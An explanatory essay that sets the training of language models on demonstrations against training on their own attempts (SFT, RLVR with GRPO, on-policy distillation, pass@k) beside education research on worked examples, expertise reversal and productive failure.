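# When learning from others' examples beats learning from one's own attempts

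## Learning from demonstrations and learning from own attempts: the terms

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to learned probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write working programs. For this they can use demonstrations, which are complete solutions by a person or another model, and the model's own attempts, which researchers call rollouts. Teachers have long argued over a similar choice, whether students learn more from studying worked solutions or from trying the problems themselves.

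The equation 2(x + 3) = 14 can illustrate both kinds of training. An expert might write, "Expand the bracket: 2x + 6 = 14. Subtract 6: 2x = 8. Divide by 2: x = 4." A common mistake is to double the x but not the 3, which gives 2x + 3 = 14 and x = 5.5. Current models solve this easily, so suppose a weak model gets it right in about 25 per cent of its attempts. That percentage is the model's pass rate on the problem.

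Models read and write text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. Given the problem and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call this rule for choosing the next token the model's policy, a word from reinforcement learning. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, spell out the parallel: the problem plus the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the whole output is a trajectory. If q is the problem and y is a solution of n tokens, the probability that the model writes exactly that solution is a product:

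π(y | q) = π(y₁ | q) × π(y₂ | q, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly. A solution of thirty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total probability of only about 0.21.

### Four ways to train on the same problem

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take the expert's solution and raise the probability of each of its tokens. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For one solution it is

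loss = −[log π(y₁ | q) + log π(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

and training averages this over all the solutions in the dataset. Suppose the text so far ends in "2x +", and the weak model gives probability 0.7 to "3" and 0.2 to the expert's "6". That token adds −log 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. A little later the model gives "14" a probability of 0.98, and that token adds only 0.02. Training therefore moves the model a good deal on the "6" and hardly at all on the "14". The model writes nothing itself during this process. At every position the training program supplies the expert's preceding tokens, including at places where the model would already have gone wrong. (Hence a worry about compounding errors, which belongs with machine learning's own arguments.)

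When the expert is another model, learning from it is usually called distillation, with the learner called the student and the expert called the teacher. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes two uses of the word. In everyday use it means SFT on the teacher's text, while in the technical sense it means training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. For example, the teacher might begin by expanding the bracket with probability 0.6 and by dividing both sides by 2 with probability 0.35. A single written solution shows only one of these openings, but the probabilities include both. To match them, a developer ordinarily needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and both models need to split text into tokens the same way. A developer who can only read the outputs of another company's model therefore has to train on the text.

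SFT also works on text from the model itself. The weak model writes several solutions, a program keeps those that end in x = 4, and training applies the same loss to them. Researchers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. The remaining solutions can differ in method. One may expand the bracket, while another may divide first and get x + 3 = 7. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example where several sampled solutions reach the correct answer of 10, some in two calculation steps and some in one. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, such training does not penalise wrong solutions, and it reinforces all the correct ones equally.

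Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also starts from the model's own attempts, but it turns the result of the check into a reward. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, the model receives a reward only if an automatic check finds its answer correct. Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with simple programs. One compared final answers in mathematics, and others tested whether a response obeyed a constraint in the instructions. For code, the check can be a set of tests.

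A reward of 1 means little until one knows how the other attempts did. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), that samples several attempts at the same problem and uses their average reward as the point of comparison. In its plainest form the group-relative reward of attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average(r₁, …, r_G)

where G is the number of attempts. With four attempts at the equation, of which one is right, the average is 0.25:

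| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 5.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | x = 4 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 3 | x = 5.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | x = 11 | 0 | −0.25 |

Training now raises the probability of the tokens in attempt 2, with weight 0.75, and lowers that of the tokens in the other three, with weight 0.25 each. Every token in an attempt gets the same number, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. In attempt 1, the model expanded the bracket wrongly and then solved the resulting equation correctly, yet both steps receive −0.25. If three attempts had been right, each would have received +0.25 and the single failure −0.75. If all four fail, every difference is zero and the problem provides no reward signal.

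GRPO as first published also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here is 0.43, so +0.75 becomes +1.73 and −0.25 becomes −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops this division, arguing that it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when attempts are marked only right or wrong, the update always points from the wrong attempts towards the right ones. Its multiplier is exactly the standard deviation with the division and the square of the standard deviation without it. For one success in four the multipliers are 0.43 and 0.19; for two in four they are 0.50 and 0.25. An evenly split group has the largest multiplier either way, but the division makes the difference from other groups proportionally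 smaller.

On-policy distillation keeps the student's own attempts and replaces the automatic check with a teacher model. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, gave an early version for language models. The student writes a solution, and the teacher, reading the same text, supplies its own probabilities for each next token. In a common implementation the score of a token is

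score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

In the earlier example, the student that writes "2x + 3 = 14" gave the "3" a probability of 0.7. A competent teacher might give it 0.01. The score would then be about −4.25, a heavy penalty at the point of the mistake. At the end the student writes "5.5". Given the equation already written, the teacher also assigns 5.5 a high probability, so the score there is close to zero.

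That last detail also occurs in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows a small student model's attempt at a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that opened the misleading lines of thought but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it. Such token scores measure agreement with the teacher, given what the student has already written, rather than whether the answer is correct.

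### Pass rate and pass@k

A pass rate depends on both the model and the problem, so by this measure the same model can be close to expert on one task and a novice on another. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) asked Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, to write short Python functions, and ran tests on the results. A single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9 when the task was to add one to every number in a list, 0.17 when it was to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 when it was to decode a string whose characters had been rotated in groups of three.

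The related measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the decoding task, which almost always fails on one attempt, has a pass@100 of about 39 per cent. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the full set of 164 problems with one attempt at each and 70.2 per cent with a hundred.

In practice nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k among them contains a success:

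pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 2, the four attempts at the equation form six pairs, three of which contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.5, while the naive formula gives 0.44. Both measures also depend on how randomly the model samples its tokens. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest with low randomness, while pass@100 was highest with much more randomness, since varied attempts are more likely to include a success. Pass rates are therefore hard to compare without their sampling settings.

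### What the choice runs together

The four kinds of training differ in who wrote the text, who judges it, how dense the feedback is, and whether the model learns from failures. The phrase "others' examples or own attempts" describes only the first of these differences.

| Training | Author of the text | Judge | Feedback | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on an expert's solution | Expert | Whoever chose the solution | A target for every token | Usually absent |
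| SFT on own correct samples | The model | Automatic check | One verdict: keep or discard | Discarded |
| RLVR | The model | Automatic check | One score per attempt | Pushed down |
| On-policy distillation | The model | Teacher model | A score for every token | Scored like any other attempt |

Training is on-policy if the current model produced the text it trains on, and off-policy if another source or an earlier version of the model did. If developers sample a thousand solutions from a model today and train it on them for a week, the later updates are, strictly speaking, off-policy, because the model has changed since it wrote the solutions. Zhao and colleagues warn against confusing this distinction with the one between offline and online learning, which is about whether the data is fixed or keeps growing through new interaction.

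The mathematics of the updates gives another reason to consider these differences separately. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. Both change the log-probability of a text. SFT does so for demonstrations, all with weight 1, and reinforcement learning does so for the model's own samples, with the reward as the weight. SFT on the model's own fresh, correct samples is therefore reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 and no group average subtracted. Bay and Yearick note that subtracting a baseline of this kind preserves the gradient on average and reduces its noise. The subtraction also makes failures less likely, which may matter a great deal with four attempts, but it doesn't by itself change the goal of training.

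The author of the attempts, the learner and the teacher can also be three different models. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026), for example, takes the attempts from a separate "negative" model instead of the student. The teacher can also be the student itself with extra information, such as a hint about a bug, which Lambert calls self-distillation. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student's attempts get feedback based on the teacher's answers, without access to the teacher's token probabilities. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), by contrast, a judge model comments on the whole attempt, and a teacher that has read the comments turns them into predictions for each token.

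*DeepSeekMath* also tried feedback of intermediate density, with a reward for each step of a solution. Yu and colleagues describe supervised methods that use failures by giving wrong solutions a negative weight, and Jiang and colleagues describe a form of reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers and ignores right ones.

SFT on an expert's solutions and RLVR differ in who writes the solutions, what judges them, how dense the feedback is, and how failures are treated. If one method produces better models, that result alone does not show which difference is responsible.

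### The same question about students

Education researchers study the question by comparing groups of learners. One group might study a written solution to 2(x + 3) = 14 and several problems like it, while another tries to solve the same problems, before both take the same test. Researchers usually report the outcome as an effect size, the difference between the two group averages in units of standard deviation. Suppose the first group averages 70 points, the second averages 65, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10. The effect size, written d, is (70 − 65) / 10 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the first group did better than about 69 per cent of the second. A variant, g, includes a slight correction for small samples. Machine-learning papers mostly report differences in percentage points instead, which can be converted to effect sizes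 only if the standard deviation is known. The same five-point difference would be an effect size of 0.25 if the standard deviation were 20.

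## The case for studying worked examples first and withdrawing them later

*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes experiments by John Sweller, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, that favoured showing students worked examples before asking them to practise. These students often used more efficient methods and paid more attention to the structure of the problem than students who only practised, who tended to fall back on trial and error. Around 1980, when Sweller began to study how students learn to solve problems, many prominent educators believed in plain practice. One professor of mathematics education had written in 1959 that the best way to teach problem solving was to give children lots of problems.

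A worked example states a problem and sets out an expert's solution in steps, which the student reads instead of solving the problem. In one that Atkinson and colleagues reproduce, someone draws two balls from a box of three red balls and two white ones, without putting them back. The problem is to find the probability that the first ball is red and the second is white. Step 1 gives the chance of drawing a red ball first, which is 3/5. In step 2, four balls remain and two of them are white, so the chance of drawing a white ball is 2/4. Step 3 multiplies the two probabilities to get 3/10.

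### Why a search for the solution might get in the way of learning

Sweller and his colleagues, among them Slava Kalyuga and Paul Kirschner, explain the advantage of examples with cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of human memory. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) describe working memory as where conscious thinking happens. People lose almost all new information from it within 30 seconds unless they rehearse it. It holds about seven items by an older estimate and about four by a newer one. Kirschner and colleagues conjecture that people can manage only two or three items when they have to work on them rather than just remember them.

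These limits apply only to new information. As far as anyone knows, people can bring any amount of knowledge from long-term memory into working memory. The classic evidence comes from chess. After a brief look at a position from a real game, expert players can reproduce it far better than novices can, but they do no better than novices when the pieces are placed randomly. So the experts' advantage comes from recognising patterns they know from the many games they have seen, not simply from having bigger working memories.

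Psychologists call such a stored pattern a schema. A student with the right schema recognises 2(x + 3) = 14 as a familiar type of equation and knows which steps solve it, so the equation takes up one place in working memory. A beginner has to deal with the bracket, the 2 in front of it, the x, the 3 and the 14 separately.

The beginner also has to search. The usual method is means-ends analysis, in which the student compares the present state with the goal, makes a move that reduces the difference, and compares again. For the equation, the student has to keep in mind the current line, the goal of getting x alone, the remaining obstacles, and the moves not yet tried. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), Sweller argued that this activity overlaps too little with acquiring a schema and takes up capacity the student needs for learning. A student may therefore reach x = 4 and be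 no better at the next equation. Kirschner and colleagues, who define learning as a change in long-term memory, go as far as to say that people can search for long periods with hardly any such change.

Reading a solution takes less effort than finding one. A student who sees 2(x + 3) = 14 followed by 2x + 6 = 14 only has to compare the two lines and notice the rule, without wondering whether the move was a good idea. In cognitive load theory, searching for a solution imposes extraneous load, which is effort that comes from the way of teaching and contributes nothing to learning. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, and changing the teaching method can't remove it if the student is to learn the same thing.

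Kirschner and colleagues used this argument against discovery learning, inquiry learning and problem-based teaching, which they regarded as versions of the same mistake. Advocates of these methods often want students to learn science the way scientists do it. But scientists rely on years of stored knowledge, and a student who copies their procedure has to search without it. Defenders of inquiry learning replied that good inquiry teaching includes plenty of guidance. That reply is fair, and it narrows the dispute a good deal, because cognitive load theory is an argument against leaving beginners to search unaided, and few people defend giving them no help at all. Kirschner and colleagues also allow that the advantage of guidance shrinks once learners know enough to guide themselves.

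### The algebra experiments of 1985

Sweller and Cooper started this line of research with five studies, reported in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students and found that skill in algebra resembles skill in chess. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart similar-looking equations that need different methods.

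The other four experiments tested worked examples. One group solved a series of algebra problems in the conventional way. The other group studied worked examples, each followed by a similar problem to solve. Studying an example took considerably less time than solving the equivalent problem. On later problems of the same kind, the example group was faster and made fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which held study time equal, the example group took about half as long on the test and made about a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper.

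The more successful group still solved every second problem itself, so Sweller and Cooper compared a mixture of examples and attempts with attempts alone. Much of the later research has the same design.

The benefit was also limited to problems with the same structure as the ones in training. For example, practice with 2(x + 3) = 14 would help with 5(x + 1) = 20 but not necessarily with an equation that has x on both sides. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices know algebra as a few narrow schemas, and that general rules may emerge only after much practice with a wider range of problems.

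Later work suggests that examples need not produce such narrow learning. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment by Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) in which students at a secondary technical school either studied worked solutions to six geometry problems or tried to solve the problems themselves. In each group, some students got problems of one type and others got problems of two types. The final test required students to combine what they had learned in new ways. Those who had studied examples did better on it, and they also gained more from the variety than the problem solvers did. This fits the theory rather well, because variety is useful but takes effort to learn from, and students who are not busy searching for solutions have effort to spare.

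The theory also implies that badly designed examples should fail, and some do. Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) gave students geometry examples with the diagram in one place and the explanation in another. These students did no better than students who had solved the same problems, and they were slower on the final test. When the researchers wrote the explanations into the diagram, the advantage of examples returned. Ward and Sweller (1990) found the same thing with physics homework in ordinary high-school classes. Looking back and forth between a text and a diagram uses working memory much as searching for a solution does, so a written solution helps only if following it takes little working memory.

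### How large the effect is, and compared with what

Thousands of studies of worked examples followed, but nobody pooled the ones on mathematics until Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) published *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*. They screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, which reported 55 studies and 181 effect sizes, covering students from elementary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48, nearly half a standard deviation. Worked examples helped both when students were first acquiring a skill and when they were practising it.

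Studies that showed students only correct examples found larger effects than those that used incorrect examples, either alone or with correct ones. The effects were smaller when the examples came with self-explanation prompts, which ask students to say why a step is right, even though Atkinson and colleagues had recommended encouraging students to explain examples to themselves. Their recommendation was plausible, since a student who only skims a solution will learn little from it.

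One possible reason, from cognitive load theory, is that explaining is extra work and a beginner may have no capacity left for it. However, this part of the meta-analysis compares studies that used prompts with studies that did not, and those studies may also differ in their students, topics or tests. The result is a reason to stop assuming that prompts help, but it is weaker evidence that they do harm.

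A more serious doubt is that worked examples may look good only because the comparison group learned under poor conditions. A student alone with a page of equations gets no hints and may not find out which answers are wrong. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments that addressed this doubt by using the Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that supports students while they solve problems. Some students used the standard program, and others used a version with worked examples from which steps were gradually removed. In the first experiment, the students with examples acquired about the same skill and understanding in less time, and the second experiment also found a saving in time.

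Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2012) obtained a similar result with algebra students. Three groups alternated between studying different kinds of worked examples and solving practice problems on the Cognitive Tutor, while a fourth group solved every problem on the tutor. The fourth group spent longer on the instructional problems, but then asked for fewer hints and made fewer errors on the practice problems. All four groups did equally well when they later constructed equations on paper, and again on a delayed test that included new kinds of problems.

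Compared with solving problems with a good tutor, then, studying examples saves time but does not clearly raise scores. The saved time is still useful, because a class can spend it on something else. But a teacher should not expect a gain of 0.48 over every form of practice. Beginners who solve problems alone lack feedback, among other things, and a tutor can provide that without showing them the whole solution.

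### Expertise reversal

The evidence so far concerns learners who know little about the task. In the 1990s, Kalyuga and Sweller began to ask how the effect of the same help changes as learners improve. In many experiments the benefit shrank, and in some, learners who knew more did worse with the help than without it. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

"Expertise" here means the ability to perform fluently in one specific class of tasks, the definition given in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007), so even a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding. Experts typically skip intermediate steps. Expertise depends on both the learner and the task, just as a pass rate depends on both the model and the task.

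Kalyuga tabulated effect sizes from several dozen experiments on different kinds of help. Five of the experiments compared worked examples with either problem solving or exploration, in which learners tried things out for themselves with little guidance. A positive effect size means that learners did better with worked examples.

| Task | Alternative to examples | Less knowledgeable | More knowledgeable |
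|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate geometry | Problem solving | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Use of a database program | Exploration | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Programs for relay circuits | Problem solving | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Equations for relay circuits | Exploration | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Equations for relay circuits | Problem solving | −0.26 | −0.75 |

The geometry figures come from Kalyuga and Sweller (2004), who gave high-school students a quick test and divided them at the median score. The database experiment, by Tuovinen and Sweller (1999), also compared different people. A weakness of this design is that students who already know more geometry may also differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy working alone.

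Kalyuga and colleagues' three circuit experiments, published in 2001, avoid the problem by following the same trainees over time. The researchers compared the two methods, gave all the trainees the same intensive training, and then compared the methods again on more complex tasks. They chose skills narrow enough for beginners to become relative experts in a few weeks. In the exploration experiment, trainees designed circuits on a screen and then wrote the equations for them. At first the trainees who studied examples learned more, but after the training the explorers learned more, and the effect of studying examples went from 0.69 to −0.33.

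In the last row of the table, examples had no advantage even at the start. Kalyuga suggests that these trainees already had some familiarity with the task and so were not really beginners. That is plausible, and the further drop to −0.75 after training fits it, but it is an explanation after the fact. Kalyuga made a similar judgement about a study by Seufert (2003) of students learning from scientific text and pictures. The students with the least knowledge could not use the help at all because they lacked the basic concepts, so Kalyuga counted the middle group as the novices. Both decisions are reasonable, but the theory becomes hard to refute if researchers decide who is a novice after seeing who benefits.

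The experiments were also small. Each number in the table comes from 15 to 24 people, split between two methods. With 21 people, an effect of −0.36 has a standard error of about 0.44, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.2 to 0.5. The difference between the two geometry groups is much better supported, at 1.56 with a standard error of about 0.65, and Kalyuga reports a significant interaction between knowledge and method. Tuovinen and Sweller found no difference between the methods among their more knowledgeable students, despite the effect of −0.31. The table therefore gives good evidence that examples lose their advantage as learners improve, but weaker evidence that they do harm. The evidence of harm is mainly that four of the five numbers in the last column are negative.

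A larger pool of studies strengthens the case that the negative numbers in the table reflect real harm rather than noise. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Students with low prior knowledge learned more with high support (d = 0.505), while those with high prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = −0.428). The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary-school children. These averages compare high and low support in teaching generally, so they are less direct evidence about worked examples than the table is.

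In a further experiment, Reisslein and colleagues (2006) taught electrical circuits to university engineering students, varying only the order of worked examples and practice problems. One group received each example before a matching problem. The other started with the problem and could consult the example if necessary. Putting the example first had an advantage of 0.33 among about 60 students with little prior knowledge, and a disadvantage of 0.37 among about as many with more. The advantage is smaller than most in the table and the disadvantage is about the same size as most, but the samples were about three times as large.

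### Why help might do harm

Unnecessary explanations can hurt experts because, according to Kalyuga, knowledgeable learners often cannot avoid processing guidance that is in front of them. They then have to match each step with what they already know and reconcile any differences. This cross-checking wastes working memory, just as searching for a solution does for a beginner.

In an early demonstration, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998) gave trainees wiring diagrams with written explanations inside them, or the same diagrams without text. On a fault-finding test, the text gave novices an advantage of 1.89, but after extensive training it led to a disadvantage of 0.88. The trained group also rated the plain diagrams as easier to process.

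Van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer (2008) found that part of the help in a worked example can become redundant. Some of their examples gave only the steps, while others also explained the reason for each step. After two sessions, students who had started with the explanations and then switched to steps alone did better than students who had received explanations throughout. The explanations had therefore begun to hinder students, even though both groups were still studying examples.

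Such results have other possible explanations. McNamara and colleagues (1996), who found that knowledgeable readers answered some questions better after reading a less complete science text, thought that the gaps made these readers more active. Learning and the Brain mentions motivation: close support can make a novice feel competent and an expert feel constrained. Atkinson and colleagues draw on a model of skill in four overlapping stages. Learners first solve problems by analogy with examples, then by rules they can put into words, then quickly and automatically, and finally, in many cases, by recalling a solution directly. Examples matter most in the first stage and at the start of the second, and practice makes performance automatic. On this account, examples do not harm advanced learners but take up time that would be better spent on practice.

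Difficulty ratings help to separate these explanations. If gaps help experts by making them work harder, experts should find the sparse version more demanding. In several experiments they found it less demanding, as the redundancy account predicts. But ratings are a crude measure, and more than one explanation could be correct. A stronger test would let experts skip whatever they liked. The harm should then largely disappear if it comes from compulsory cross-checking, but experts who choose to read on should still fall behind if it comes from missed practice.

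### Element interactivity as the boundary of the effect

In cognitive load theory, whether worked examples help, even for beginners, depends on element interactivity, which is roughly the number of parts a learner must hold in mind at once. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* defines interacting elements as those that a learner must process simultaneously because they are logically related. A student can learn that H stands for hydrogen without thinking of copper, so chemical symbols have low interactivity. The equation x − 3 = 2 is short, but a student must consider its symbols together to solve it.

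Interactivity is therefore different from difficulty. Learning foreign vocabulary is hard because there are thousands of words, but each word puts little strain on working memory.

The boundary follows from adding the load of the material to the load of searching for a solution. Suppose a learner can handle four elements at once. If the material requires three and an unaided search adds another three, the total is six and learning fails, so a worked example that removes the search helps a lot. If the material requires only one, the search brings the total to four, which the learner can just manage, so the example helps little. Worked examples should therefore help with equations but do very little for chemical symbols.

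Several experiments on related kinds of help support this. Sweller and Chandler (1994) found that the layout of instructions for computer programs mattered only when the material had high interactivity. Leahy and Sweller (2005) had primary-school pupils learn to read a bus timetable, either by studying the instructions or by imagining themselves carrying them out. Studying was better when the pupils were novices and worse two weeks later, when they were relative experts, and complexity roughly doubled both effects. The advantage for novices was 0.38 on simple material and 0.71 on complex material, and the later disadvantage was 0.37 and 0.80.

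Expertise also changes the number of interacting elements in a task. To a student with the right schema, x − 3 = 2 and its solution form a single element. Learning therefore lowers a task's interactivity just as replacing it with an easier task would, which is why expertise reversal can be treated as a special case of the same effect. This also explains why experts sometimes still need help. Lee and colleagues (2006) added pictures, such as burners for temperature, to a simulation of gases. When pupils had to consider two quantities at a time, the pictures helped those with little knowledge and hindered those with more. When they had to consider three, the pictures helped everyone. Atkinson and colleagues similarly allow that accomplished performers may study other experts' work to pick up a technique or refine their own.

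Low interactivity explains why the advantage of worked examples disappears, but it does not by itself explain why they become a disadvantage, since a learner with capacity to spare should do equally well either way. To explain the reversal, the theory still needs either the redundancy argument or a separate benefit from producing the answer oneself.

Interactivity is also hard to measure. Researchers estimate it by counting elements, but the right count depends on what the learner already knows, and some mental processes, such as drawing inferences, are hard to count. The idea is most useful when the same learners face a simpler and a more complex task, as the pupils with the bus timetable did, because it is then clear in advance which task has higher interactivity.

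The experiments support starting beginners on worked examples and withdrawing them as knowledge grows, but none establishes a general level of knowledge at which a teacher should switch. Learning and the Brain points out that prior knowledge is a continuum, and so is support. Kalyuga and Sweller split one group of students at the median, so a student who counts as knowledgeable in one class could count as a novice in another.

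## The case for attempting a problem before being taught

Few people on either side of the dispute about worked examples would withhold the solution altogether, so a teacher still has to decide when to show it. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, developed a teaching design called productive failure, in which students first attempt a problem that depends on a concept they have not yet learned. They usually fail, and the teacher then shows them the solution and explains the concept.

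Kapur and Roll, in *Productive Failure*, divide the lesson into two phases. In the generation phase, students produce as many solutions as they can, alone or in small groups. The teacher encourages them but does not tell them which ideas are right. In the consolidation phase, the teacher compares the students' solutions with one another and with the standard one. "Failure" means only that students do not find the standard solution by themselves. Kapur and Roll expect them to make some progress, and recommend problems that allow it.

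Productive failure requires a teacher or another expert to explain the solution after the attempt. In an interview with Terada for the education website Edutopia, Kapur said that failure builds awareness and a desire to learn, but that "in and of itself, it cannot get you to assemble knowledge". Kapur therefore agrees with Kirschner and colleagues that beginners rarely discover a standard method unaided, but disagrees with them about the order of the lesson.

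### The three footballers

In 2012 Kapur published an experiment with 133 ninth-grade students, aged 14 and 15, at a public school in Singapore. The task listed the goals that three strikers had scored in each of 20 years. Students had to invent a formula for consistency and use it to find the most consistent player. The concept they lacked was the standard deviation, which measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its mean m:

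SD = √[((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / n]

Kapur chose the numbers so that the obvious ideas would fail. All three players average 14 goals a year, and each has a best year of 19 and a worst year of 9, so neither the average nor the range separates them. Many students then look at the changes from one year to the next. If they keep the plus and minus signs, the changes cancel out. Arwen, one of the strikers, scored 14 goals in both the first year and the last, so Arwen's changes add up to zero, as if the total had never varied. Dropping the signs gives a more sensible measure:

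| Striker | Average change from year to year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Arwen | 4.42 | 2.63 |
| Backhand | 2.84 | 2.39 |
| Right | 4.79 | 3.45 |

Arwen now looks almost as erratic as Right because good and bad years alternate. If the same 20 totals had come in ascending order, Arwen's average change would have been only about half a goal. The measure depends on the order of the years, even though reordering them doesn't change how widely the totals spread. Backhand is the most consistent on both measures, so students can pick the right player even with a poor formula.

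The experiment took four 50-minute lessons, and the same teacher taught both methods. Students in the productive-failure classes spent 40 minutes on the task. The teacher then compared their solutions, worked through the standard one and set three practice problems. In the other classes, the teacher began with a series of worked examples, each followed by a similar problem, and discussed the students' mistakes. These students then used the formula they had learned to solve the footballers problem, and finished with the same three practice problems. These classes therefore alternated between examples and problems, the method that had worked so well for Sweller and Cooper.

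The groups that attempted the task first produced about six solutions each. None found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked. On a test the next day, they calculated standard deviations as well as the other students and did better on conceptual questions and transfer to new problems. In one conceptual question, students had to compare the standard deviation with an invented measure, the average gap between neighbouring scores in a sorted list. The gaps add up to the range, so this measure ignores how the scores in between are spread. In a transfer question, students had to decide whether the top physics student or the top chemistry student deserved a science prize. To answer it well, they had to judge each score against the spread of scores in its subject, which nobody had taught them to do.

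Students who generated more solutions scored higher on the test. Kapur and Roll take this as evidence that generating solutions helps, but more capable students may both generate more solutions and do better on tests.

### Why an attempt might prepare a student to learn

Kapur and Roll propose four mechanisms. First, the attempt activates what students already know, such as averages and graphs, and shows them the limits of each idea. Second, it directs their attention to the critical features of the new concept, for instance that a measure of consistency should take every year into account. Third, students explain and elaborate on these features, for example by explaining why dividing by the number of years makes careers of different lengths comparable. Fourth, they assemble the features into the full concept, mostly with the teacher's help. A student who has seen signed changes cancel out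 has some idea what the squaring in the formula is for, whereas one who has only seen the formula may learn it without understanding what each part does.

In *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011) argue that attempting a problem before being taught need not overload a beginner's working memory, because much of the problem is already familiar. Students who have never heard of the standard deviation still know about averages, graphs and differences, and they build their attempts from these. Kapur and Bielaczyc also suggest that evaluating another student's solution can take more working memory than producing one's own.

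### The pooled results

In 2021, Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies with 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. As Kapur and Roll report, students who attempted problems before instruction did better on conceptual understanding and transfer than those taught first. The average effect size was 0.36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51, and it reached 0.58 in studies that closely followed Kapur's design. The two groups did equally well on procedural knowledge.

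The benefit of attempting a problem before being taught does not contradict the benefit of worked examples, because studies of worked examples compared studying solutions with practising without them. In Sinha and Kapur's studies, both groups were taught and solved problems, and those who attempted problems first showed better understanding but not better calculation.

The trend reversed for pupils in second to fifth grade and for students learning general skills, such as how to design a controlled experiment. Both groups did slightly better with instruction first. Kapur and Roll suggest that older students are better at judging their own solutions, which matters because nobody else judges them while students are attempting the problem. Students learning general skills may not be able to tell from the problem itself that their attempt has failed.

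The meta-analysis also gives an estimate corrected for publication bias, which is 0.87, more than double the uncorrected average of 0.36. This is odd, because publication bias usually makes published effects too large. The corrected estimate is probably higher because the method uses only statistically significant results. If the true effect differs between studies, the corrected estimate mainly reflects those in which productive failure worked. The uncorrected average is a better guide to what a teacher can expect.

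### Whether the comparison groups had good teaching

Productive failure might look good because the comparison group had a poor lesson. Kapur and Bielaczyc tested this at an all-boys school in Singapore, again using the footballers task. In their first experiment, boys who attempted the task before instruction scored 6.12 out of 10 on conceptual insight, while those who had instruction first scored 3.01, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. In a later experiment, the teacher of the instruction-first class also explained ten critical features of the standard deviation, such as why deviations have to be positive and why they start from a fixed point. The boys who attempted the task first then scored 4.44 and the others 3.55, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. The boys who attempted first also no longer did better at analysing data, and their lead on a near-transfer question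 was not significant. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from explanations missing from the ordinary lesson, which a teacher can give without having students attempt the problem first.

In each of these experiments, only one class used each method, so any other difference between the classes could look like an effect of the method. Kapur's *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014) addressed this weakness with two randomised studies. Both methods again led to high procedural knowledge, and attempting the problem first again led to better understanding and transfer.

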